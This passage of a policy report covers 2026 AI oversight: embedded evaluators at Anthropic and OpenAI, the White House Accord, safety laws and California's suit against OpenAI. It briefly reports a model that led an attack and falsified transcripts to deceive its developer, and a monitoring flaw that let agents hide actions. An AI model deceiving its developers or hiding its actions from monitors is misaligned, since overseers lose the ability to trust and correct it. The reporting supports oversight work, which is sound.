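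Competition law is a serious obstacle to the middle two versions. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty is similar. A joint decision to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel that restricts output. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is dangerous.

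Informal government support would not solve the antitrust problem. The US Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity just because officials had known about their price scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers can still warn each other about a specific danger without agreeing what to sell, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, or jointly lobby for a law. EU law also exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and could not be achieved with a milder restriction. A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the problem, so developers who want to stop together have good reason to ask governments to impose one.

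Dario Amodei took up the idea in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that step has made the most progress. The second has advanced mainly through Pachocki's proposal for shared limits, which still includes no number for them.

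### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, ideally with the same access as an ordinary employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluator could observe a model during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This would address one gap in the July investigation, which began only after the damage had occurred.

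Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying its own evaluator. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a further reason to avoid alarming conclusions.

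A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its results. It also said that evaluators must be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic can still remove evidence from METR's reports, as it did with the October assessment.

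Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

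The terms differ between assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

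These protections are useful but fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

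Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, which supports part of the complaint.

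An earlier trial shows what evaluators can find with deeper access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public received a broad summary of their 61-page report, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

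Companies legitimately worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. Inspectors under a treaty would face the same conflict. It should be much easier to resolve between METR and OpenAI, because they are in the same country, OpenAI chose its visitors, and the visitors used OpenAI's laptops on its premises. If the two still struggle to agree on what METR may read and publish, American and Chinese inspectors will find it far harder.

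### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX made a joint promise to the US government on 29 September 2026. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they agreed to strengthen their internal controls, create teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) sets out these four commitments, none of which requires a company to stop anything.

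Trump later put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's members met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for its board committee to review compliance by that same day.

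The dates make the Accord easier to judge, since anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor, though it is harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Each company writes its own minimum standards and its own board committee reviews them, so two companies could both comply while having very different levels of safety.

The Accord could still acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name* (2026), points out that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when all its main competitors did. But this would usually happen after someone had been harmed, and only where a court had jurisdiction.

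### Laws that let developers write the rules

Several laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, require developers to have internal governance but leave most of its content up to them. Like the California law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

The EU's code of practice is more specific about content. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached, but each company chooses its own levels. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties bind developers whether they sign or not.

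| | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required, though developers must disclose how far they used outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
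| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluation before release, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Publication may matter more, because it gives employees, journalists and prosecutors a written promise to compare with what the company did.

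Whether AI laws cover the July attack depends largely on definitions. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts might qualify, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that they don't. The European rules apply to models on the EU market, but the model that led the attack was never meant for release.

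California has turned to older laws instead. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models and failed to follow its internal policies. The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

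That reply may be true, but it helps the case for regulation more than it helps OpenAI, because letting each laboratory choose its own solution is a poor way to solve a problem they all share. The suit could also let a judge decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, a question that none of the newer laws settles.

Strict action against AI developers could cost California a lot of money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI, but he asked the court to make its work safer rather than to end it.
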